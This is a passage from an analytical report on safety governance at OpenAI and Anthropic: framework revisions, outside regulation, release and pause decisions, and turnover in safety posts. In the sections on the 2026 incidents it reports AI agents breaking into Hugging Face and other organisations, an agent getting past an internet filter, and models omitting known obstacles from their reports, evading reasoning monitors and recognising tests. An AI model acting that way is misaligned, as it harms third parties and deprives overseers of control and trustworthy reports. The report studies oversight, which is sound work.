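Removing persuasion from the framework was a bigger change. Under the beta version, OpenAI could not sell a model that still scored High for manipulating people after safeguards were applied. OpenAI now handles political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. The SAG no longer has a framework rule to apply if a model is dangerously persuasive. The system card for the next day's release gives results only for the three remaining categories, so it is unclear whether the change made that release easier.

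Version 2 also allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

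These conditions are better than nothing, particularly the public announcement, but they can still allow standards to fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts at misuse and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its own to stop only 50 per cent and still be more protective than the competitor. It would have to argue that this added little to the overall risk, but that would be fairly easy if most malicious users could already switch to the competitor's model.

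Anthropic needs approval from its board and the trust before it relies heavily on this kind of argument. OpenAI's framework has no comparable requirement. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause.

OpenAI has not identified who proposed version 2. Sandhini Agarwal, the SAG's chair at the time, may well have helped write it. The board could have reversed the decision, but there is no public sign that the board or the Preparedness team objected.

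### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again, after the Hugging Face attack and the pause on Astra. Constantin reported that the company thought the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, no longer suited its models.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by 18 November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI described its new reviews of internal use in a general account of its safety practices, not in a new version of the framework.

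So far the rules have been getting stricter. OpenAI now requires a monitoring system for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin put the extra computing at roughly 20 per cent. With a fixed number of chips, this would mean about 17 per cent less training (1 − 1/1.2). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI would also add safeguards earlier in development and apply tougher ones as it scaled up the later stages of training.

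These are operating rules, however, and the new framework could still be looser in other ways. For example, OpenAI could keep the monitoring but raise the Critical threshold, or give managers more freedom to decide when safeguards are sufficient.

Under version 2, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, so it had to work out that standard while Astra was on hold. *Path to Astra* described the safeguards the model required, and OpenAI began releasing the model soon afterwards. This is less troubling than lowering an existing standard, because OpenAI was adding safeguards where it had no detailed rule before, but it still wrote the requirements knowing which model had to meet them.

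Pachocki and Glaese publicly supported the tougher measures. OpenAI has not disclosed who is drafting the new framework or whether the SAG has reviewed it. The Safety and Security Committee could probably use its right of approval to object. The Preparedness team is less likely to lead the work than it was in 2023, because OpenAI divided the team's responsibilities by subject in July.

### What outside rules fix

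California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

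SB 53 makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework or change it secretly, but it does not require anyone outside the company to approve a change, or impose a waiting period. If the law had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could still have relaxed its security standard on the 14th, launched Opus 4 on the 22nd and explained the change in June.

Companies can also choose which of their documents to use for compliance. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin criticised as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding rules on internal deployment. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with California's law and the European Union's code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its main approach to severe risks. Separate documents make sense because the laws define catastrophic risk differently from the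 companies. But a company could then loosen its stricter voluntary policy without changing the document that the law makes it follow.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers company organisation in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assigning responsibility for overseeing and managing severe risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for independently checking that it is effective. They must also give enough resources to the people who hold these responsibilities. When they update their frameworks, they have to record what changed and why, and send the new version to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

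A company that follows the code must make clear, at least internally, who is responsible. It can still choose the people, decide whether a safety officer has a veto and set most of its own thresholds. The AI Office may question a weak framework, and the European Commission can enforce the AI Act, which underlies the code, so a signatory has less freedom in practice than the code's flexible wording suggests.

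The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It could matter most at Google and Meta, neither of which has announced a board committee that can stop a release. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could give the committee only an advisory role or abandon it.

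Amodei now argues for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. None of the three outside rules requires a company to keep its current thresholds.

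## What happened when the powers were tested

Since 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made several decisions in which safety procedures could have slowed them down or cost them money. Company documents establish some of the facts, but others come only from unnamed employees or are still in dispute. Google has disclosed no comparable episode, and Meta has disclosed only the Muse delay.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

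Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained the right to use its models in Microsoft products. The two companies later set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve powerful models before either company deployed them. Its members came from both companies, but little is public about who they were or how they voted. The board had more formal authority than OpenAI's later Safety Advisory Group (SAG), because a deployment needed its consent. But it relied on each company to submit its own deployment plans.

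In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said others had told him that Microsoft did this without the board's approval (Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, The New York Times). He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

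Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but corrected himself after the article appeared. He said Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand but approved them later.

Microsoft's correction therefore documents that the test ran without the board's approval, but the claim that the board failed to act afterwards is second-hand. The test may have been small enough to do little harm. Even so, the board could only hear about the decision and endorse it, because refusing approval could not undo a test Microsoft had already run.

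OpenAI's own board of directors knew even less. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI* (Hagey, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, reports that an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and told them about the missing approval. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had not mentioned it during the meeting.

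Hagey also describes two disputed statements about approvals. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

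These details come mostly from people Hagey does not name. Toner has supported the general complaint on the record, saying in a May 2024 podcast that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, answered that an outside review had found that safety concerns were not behind Altman's dismissal. That finding does not settle whether Altman's statements about the approvals were accurate. He may have misunderstood what the joint board had approved, but the directors would have been misinformed either way, and most of them would not have known to ask.

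### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. On 17 November, four of them (Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the formal right to dismiss him, which was the strongest right anyone at OpenAI held.

The directors could not keep Altman out. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the dismissal put in doubt. As Stokel-Walker recounts, Altman was back four days after the dismissal, and of the directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

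Accounts differ on whether this was a dispute about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode and concluded in March 2024 that the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also found that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner's account is compatible with much of this, since one reason she gave for not trusting Altman was what he had told the board about safety.

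The episode is weak evidence about whether a board could block a dangerous model, because no release was at stake. It is much better evidence about whether a board can remove a chief executive, which is the threat behind all its other powers. A chief executive has less reason to respect a committee's decision if the directors behind it cannot remove him. The directors had also given staff and investors very little explanation, which made it harder to win them over. A board that dismissed a chief executive over a specific model, and had test results to support its decision, might have kept more support.

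### Testing before the GPT-4o launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was one of the first big tests of the beta Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had published five months earlier. The Safety Advisory Group advised leadership, which had the final decision. The Safety and Security Committee was formed 15 days after the launch.

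Three unnamed people told The Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that safety staff felt pressured to finish their tests in time. The newspaper's article, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024), reported that the tests took about a week. One of the sources said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

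A member of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, replied that the team had completed the tests but agreed that the schedule had been tight. The member said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In a second report, Seetharaman (2024) wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the testers had nine days. Unnamed sources told her that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card rated the model's persuasiveness in text as borderline "medium", a level at which the framework permitted release. If that rating is right, a longer test would not have prevented the release, but leadership would still have been lucky, because it had to decide before all the evidence was in.

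The public also had to wait for that evidence until OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after the model's launch. Yet *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an OpenAI post from April 2025, lists GPT-4o among the models released with Preparedness findings.

There is no public record of what the SAG recommended, or of anyone on it asking for more time. Leadership could control the outcome without overruling the SAG, because fixing the date limited what the testers could find out and therefore what the SAG could object to. Release was the default, and a group that can only advise has to produce strong evidence quickly to change that.

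OpenAI has defended faster testing in general. After reports in 2025 that it had sharply cut the time for safety tests since GPT-4, Johannes Heidecke said automation had helped the company find "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests can check more answers in a day than people can, but they are less useful for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

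### OpenAI's agents and the August pauses

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was a different kind of test because OpenAI had not planned to release anything. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the company's incident report.

The SAG and the SSC could hardly have stopped an attack that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. The company was not running its monitoring system on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The decision not to monitor it was probably the most important risk decision of the summer. There is no sign that a committee made it, or that anyone recognised it as a risk decision at the time.

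OpenAI acted more forcefully once it knew. On 7 August, it paused some of its work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

Executives, mainly Pachocki and Mia Glaese, presented these decisions to the public, and they and Altman most likely made them. The SAG may have advised them. The SSC was overseeing the investigation into the attack, so it was presumably well informed by August. But OpenAI does not appear to have published any decision by either body to pause training.

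The pauses had downsides for OpenAI, so they are good evidence that its leaders will slow down after a serious incident, when attention from the press and the government means that carrying on has downsides too. Outsiders can learn little from them about what would happen if the SSC wanted a pause and the executives did not.

### Astra and its successors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after it rated the model Critical for cyberattacks. Only a limited set of organisations had access at first, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out the Critical level, so the company settled on the safeguards quickly.

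OpenAI's leadership had the final say over the release, with advice from the SAG. OpenAI has not published the SAG's recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether leadership followed it. The SSC could have halted the release but did not, possibly because it was satisfied.

A second pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had paused all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. Reports differ on the cause of the wider pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to this agent, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

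The company then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. This is the best public example of a safety concern stopping a planned OpenAI release. The objection seems to have started with researchers and safety staff and persuaded whoever made the decision.

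The public record doesn't show who that was. Altman had agreed earlier in September that frontier companies should pace themselves, so he had no obvious reason to resist. The SSC's role, if any, is also unknown.

On 17 November, about seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in which Mowshowitz goes through the system card for the new model and a companion called Sol, shows how mixed the safety results were:

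- Astra was again Critical for cyberattacks. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders at the High level for AI self-improvement.
- Astra and Sol scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work.
- In some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.
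- Both models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this partly fixed the problem.

OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users, and GPT-6.2 still had a related weakness. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, so it may have been much better than GPT-6.1 at this. But OpenAI has no published standard for honest reporting, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 met the original standard or OpenAI changed it. OpenAI writes in the card that "we determined" the risk levels, but doesn't specify who decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

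### Mythos and the summer pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. METR tested an early version of Mythos in March, which is independent evidence that Anthropic had the model months before its general release.

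The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could have caused the delay by not approving the release, but Anthropic has not said what part the RSO played. Amodei listed the delay among his examples of costly safety decisions, so he evidently supported it, at least afterwards. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on the list were expensive but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

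On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, steps it described in a 31 August post on improving its alignment and security work. It also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration, not of bad goals in the model. According to Mowshowitz, it later backed away from that letter.

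The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) does not seem to have required these pauses. In February, Anthropic had dropped its binding promise to stop, and a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. When Anthropic paused in the summer, it was using the freedom to pause that it had confirmed in April. This evidence is limited, because a voluntary pause leaves no record of who asked for it.

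### The November determination

The threshold for automated AI research did produce a formal determination. Zinner compares three versions of one passage in Anthropic's prospectus:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards; no current model exceeded the threshold |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice an acceleration in time before; it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
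| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, the level at which the threshold applies. In its review of 5 November, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the July models had not crossed the threshold.

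On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Because the range was so wide, the data alone could not establish whether Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study and the policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed it, Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

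Anthropic's own statement on the reported activation of part of the RSP is the prospectus amendment of 10 November, which Techkoll summarised. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned of the determination before the company told the general public directly.

The activated part is probably the plans that the policy attaches to this threshold. Anthropic intends to record the critical steps in its AI development and have AI search those records for suspicious behaviour by employees and models, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and better tests of its filters. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. It told investors in the prospectus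 that it was still evaluating the implications of the determination.

The policy makes the RSO responsible for interpreting the threshold, so the RSO should have been closely involved. But the statement Zinner quotes identifies its author only as "we". Sam McCandlish, the former RSO, was the most visible person on the safety side. In the message ETV Bharat reproduced, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also defended the redactions, while admitting that they made METR's work harder to check.

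Anthropic's directors may have had more reason than usual to examine the determination. In the United States, a majority of a company's directors must sign the registration statement for a share offering, and they can be personally liable if it is misleading. The stock-market listing therefore gave the board a formal responsibility that the RSP did not, which might explain why such a candid sentence first appeared in a document for investors.

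### Delaying the next model

In its last big decision of the year, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, until January, a delay of at least six weeks. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November, Amodei denied that a safety incident had caused the delay. He said Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security work, had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied in January.

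Amodei also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. If Anthropic had a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would leave it 76 days to use each model to improve the next before that one arrived. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify any of this. They never saw the original November date and won't see the day the training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough, and it also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

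This criticism is reasonable but slightly overstated. In its October prospectus, where a false statement could have brought lawsuits, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something. Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check when training starts and, if Anthropic lets them, publish what they find.

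Anthropic has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times. Tech Trenches says the pause covers some newer models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve, which would explain why Mythos 5.2 was already on sale. The RSO's view is again missing from the public account.

### The decisions compared

| Decision | Formal right | Who decided, as far as is known | Quality of the evidence |
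|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test of early GPT-4, 2022 | Deployment Safety Board: approve | Microsoft; the board approved afterwards | Documented, after a denial |
| Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | OpenAI's board | The board, until staff and investors forced a reversal | Documented; role of safety disputed |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Leadership, advised by the SAG | Leadership | Short testing reported by unnamed sources and partly conceded; adequacy disputed |
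| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September 2026 | Leadership; possibly the SSC | Probably executives | Pauses documented; decision-makers not public |
| GPT-6 Astra release, September 2026 | Leadership, advised by the SAG; the SSC could halt | Leadership, on paper; the SSC did not halt it | Release documented; advice not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, September 2026 | Same as GPT-6 Astra | Unknown; researchers and safety staff raised concerns | Delay and reason documented |
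| Mythos held back, February to June 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive and RSO | Unknown; Amodei supported it | Mostly Amodei's account |
| Anthropic's pauses, summer 2026 | Chief executive and RSO | Unknown | Company's own account |
| AI research threshold, November 2026 | RSO: interpret the policy | "We" | Documented in the prospectus |
| Next model's training postponed, autumn 2026 | Chief executive and RSO | Unknown; Amodei announced it | Prospectus and Amodei's account |

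Safety staff seem to have had more influence in 2026 than in 2022 or 2024. Nobody has reported that OpenAI skipped a required approval for Astra, and the company gave up a launch date for GPT-6.1, which it apparently would not do for GPT-4o. One reason may be that people who wanted more time could now point to the attack on Hugging Face instead of a hypothetical danger.

### Has a safety body overruled a chief executive?

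No public record appears to show a safety post or committee stopping a release that the chief executive wanted. The two formal requests for delay that Zico Kolter described in court come closest. But he also testified that the SSC had met no pushback, which suggests Altman accepted the requests or at least did not fight them. In the GPT-6.1 and Mythos cases, the chief executive may have wanted the delay as much as anyone.

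The known conflicts went against the oversight bodies. Microsoft ran a test without the approval it needed, and OpenAI's board lost most of its members after it dismissed the chief executive. The public record probably overstates how often such bodies lose. Somebody inside a company that bypasses its safety body may be angry enough to tell a journalist, but members who get their way in a private meeting have no reason to complain, and the company would usually prefer to announce the delay as its own responsible choice.

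One would also expect no recorded vetoes from a committee that everybody takes seriously. Suppose a chief executive has a model with an unresolved safety problem, and launching it now instead of fixing it first would gain him 100, in any unit. If the committee halted the launch, he would lose 300 through embarrassment. If p is the chance of a halt, his expected gain from trying to launch is 100(1 − p) − 300p, or 100 − 400p, so he should try only if p is below 25 per cent.

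Over ten such models, three different committees would produce these results:

| Chance that the committee halts a flawed model | What the chief executive does | Expected vetoes | Flawed models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Submits all ten as they are | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | Submits all ten as they are | 1 | 9 |
| 50% | Fixes all ten first | 0 | 0 |

The committee that has issued a veto is nearly as bad as the one that never objects. The strongest committee also issues no vetoes, because the chief executive has learned not to send it models it would block. A real chief executive would not know p exactly and would sometimes guess wrong, so a strong committee might still issue an occasional veto. A rising number of vetoes could mean that a committee is getting stronger or that managers have started sending it worse models.

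Kolter says OpenAI has often waited while the SSC asked for more data, which could mean the committee is strong. But it could still be weak if managers send it only models they have already decided to fix or release.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but its threat to replace directors may be less credible. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the founders and employees might override the trust in a fight over delaying a model by a couple of months. They would have much more at stake than OpenAI's staff did when they revolted in 2023. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's employees at about $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average, so a disputed delay that cut the share price by 10 per cent would cost the average employee more than $4 million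 on paper.

However, dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes, according to NPR. Any one founder could therefore block the dissolution. Both people known to have served as RSO are co-founders, so either could do more to protect the trust as a founder than the RSP lets an RSO do.

A strong committee and a weak one can both have no vetoes, so a published count of vetoes would not be enough to tell them apart. It would help more to compare each model's launch date and safeguards in the plan the committee first saw with those at release. If the committee's questions regularly led to later dates or stronger safeguards, it would have real authority even if it had never formally halted anything.

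## What turnover in the posts shows

Safety officers seldom talk publicly about the arguments they lose, so outsiders often look for clues in who leaves a post and what they do next. Three people have been OpenAI's Head of Preparedness since the company created the post in 2023, none for longer than about nine months, and the post has been empty for more than a third of the time. Turnover is good evidence of whether OpenAI needed someone in the post to release models, but much weaker evidence of why any particular person left.

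### Who held the posts, and for how long

| Post | Holder | In post | Length | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | About 9 months | AI reasoning research at OpenAI |
| | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to March 2025 | About 8 months | Healthcare applications at OpenAI |
| | Nobody | March 2025 to February 2026 | About 10 months | |
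| | Dylan Scandinaro | February 2026 to about the end of July 2026 | Under 6 months | Self-improving AI at OpenAI |
| | Nobody named | Since about the end of July 2026 | Nearly 4 months by late November | |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Sam McCandlish | 2023 to October 2024 | About a year | Still at Anthropic; leads much of its safety work |
| | Jared Kaplan | Since October 2024, if he still holds it | Up to 2 years | |
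| Chair of the Safety and Security Committee, OpenAI | Bret Taylor | May to September 2024 | Under 4 months | Still chairs the board |
| | Zico Kolter | Since September 2024 | Over 2 years | |

Some of these dates are approximate because OpenAI did not announce when Mądry and Candela left the post. Obsolete reported that Candela wrote on LinkedIn in mid-April 2025 that he had made the move three weeks earlier. Sam Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on 3 February 2026 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

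Scandinaro's exit became public through the dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded his team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that he no longer led the team. OpenAI does not appear to have named a successor.

Kolter has lasted much longer. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, still described him as the committee's chair in September 2026.

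### Launches while the post was empty

If OpenAI had needed the Head of Preparedness to approve its models, it would have had to stop releasing them when Candela left, appoint an acting head or break its own rules. It kept releasing them, and it named no acting head. The main releases during the two vacancies were:

| Model | Release | Who judged the evidence, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Unknown; OpenAI published no safety report |
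| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | The SAG, under the framework's rules |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The SAG, under the framework's rules |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | November and December 2025 | The SAG, if OpenAI counted them as new frontier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | The SAG, under the framework's rules; OpenAI published the findings as "we" |
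| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | The same |

OpenAI told reporters that GPT-4.1 did not need a safety report because it was not a frontier model. David Robinson, whose title was Safety Transparency Lead, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Several of those launches probably happened during the first vacancy.

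OpenAI was also in no hurry to fill the post. Altman advertised it publicly on 27 December 2025, about nine months after Candela's move, and announced an appointment 38 days later. OpenAI may have searched privately before that, but nine months would have been a very long time to wait to advertise the post if launches had depended on it. The post had such a low profile by then that when Rogelberg wrote about the advertisement, he named Mądry as the previous head and did not mention Candela.

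OpenAI has another explanation for why launches could continue. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG, whose chair, Sandhini Agarwal, judged which safeguards were necessary. She had become chair around five weeks before Candela moved. On this account, OpenAI had reassigned his responsibilities before leaving his post empty, so no work went undone.

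The vacancy fits this account and the view that the head never had much power equally well, since launches would continue in either case. The written rules are more helpful because leadership has had the final say under both versions of the framework. OpenAI could therefore have moved much responsibility to the SAG without giving it the right to decide.

Filling the post also did not guarantee that the safety evidence was ready on time. Mądry held it when OpenAI launched GPT-4o after about a week of tests, and Candela held it when the company released Deep Research, a web-research tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report.

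Outsiders can learn much less from the vacancy about how good the tests were. A good head might have spotted a dangerous capability that everyone else missed, or persuaded the testers to spend another week on a model, and outsiders would have seen the same launch a few days later. They do not know OpenAI's internal schedules, so they cannot rule out that the vacancy sometimes delayed a launch.

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework about three weeks after Candela left the post. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the update but criticised the company for quietly dropping a promise to test models fine-tuned for risky subjects such as bioengineering. OpenAI said Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version, so the vacancy probably did not cause the change. But nobody held the post when outsiders began asking about the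 change.

The second vacancy was a harder test of whether OpenAI could do without the post, because its models had become more dangerous. According to OpenAI's September account, Astra was the first model it had designated as Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI released Astra, paused training and held back GPT-6.1 without a named Head of Preparedness, so it evidently didn't need one to launch a model or to stop one.

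### Five explanations for a departure

Someone might leave a safety post because they lost a dispute with the chief executive, preferred another job in the company, were moved out in a reorganisation, were exhausted, or got a better offer elsewhere. Several of these reasons can apply at once, and the company will usually describe the departure as a new opportunity whatever the cause.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence against it |
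|---|---|---|
| Defeat in a dispute | A record that leadership rejected the holder's advice shortly before; a much more junior successor | Leadership had just adopted the holder's main proposals |
| More valued work | The new job has more staff, money or access to the chief executive | The holder loses rank and soon leaves the company |
| Reorganisation | Several reporting lines change at about the same time | Somebody else takes over the same post with the same duties |
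| Exhaustion | A lighter job or a long break | An equally demanding job straight away |
| Better offer | Higher pay or rank at another employer | No new job to go to |

The most useful evidence would be a record of the post holder being overruled, but outsiders almost never have one. The successor's rank is easier to find out but also easier to misread, since a company may promote a junior person because she is very good. A long vacancy mostly shows how much the employer wants the post filled. It is weak evidence about why the last holder left, though a company that has just forced someone out over a dispute may be reluctant to hire another critic.

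### Mądry's move to reasoning research

Mądry left the post two months after the rushed GPT-4o tests, and days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns at the company. The timing makes a dispute plausible. The former senior employee who thought nobody else in a safety role had real power found the move particularly alarming.

But no public record shows that leadership rejected Mądry's advice, or even that he asked for more time on GPT-4o. Reasoning research was also some of the most valued work at OpenAI in July 2024. The company released its first reasoning model that September, and Rogelberg reports that safety remained a related part of Mądry's work.

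The succession is mixed evidence about the post's authority. Candela had been a manager since 2009, so he was not a junior replacement. However, The Information reported that Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, began managing the team's daily operations. Someone four years out of university could do that job very well, but would probably find it harder than an MIT professor would to tell Altman that a launch had to be delayed.

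The most likely explanation for Mądry's move seems to be that the new work was more valued, but the move could still do harm. If a company regularly moves its most respected safety people to more attractive jobs, its safety posts will lose influence even though nobody was punished.

### Candela's move to healthcare

Candela gave a personal reason. He wrote that he had not contributed code for 11 years, felt increasingly disconnected from hands-on work, and had become an "intern" in a team working on healthcare applications of AI. The title fits someone who was tired of managing, and few people would invent such a humble one to hide being forced out, though someone in that position might give a similar account.

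A reorganisation probably contributed too. Agarwal had already taken charge of governance, and OpenAI said it had distributed the rest of the preparedness work among several teams. If so, Candela's job had shrunk before he left, and the company had less reason to replace him. The long vacancy supports this. OpenAI also said he would probably stay involved in preparedness "in some capacity", which suggests they had not fallen out badly.

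### Scandinaro's arrival and exit

Scandinaro had worked at Anthropic for about nine months when OpenAI recruited him. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, his LinkedIn profile lists him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic and, before that, a product manager at Google DeepMind. OpenAI offered him a more senior title, in a job it had advertised with a high salary. A better offer explains this move well, and nothing suggests he left Anthropic in protest.

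Scandinaro was out of the post less than six months after Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere" for the role. Altman had also said the two would work closely on changes across the entire company, which seemed to promise real influence.

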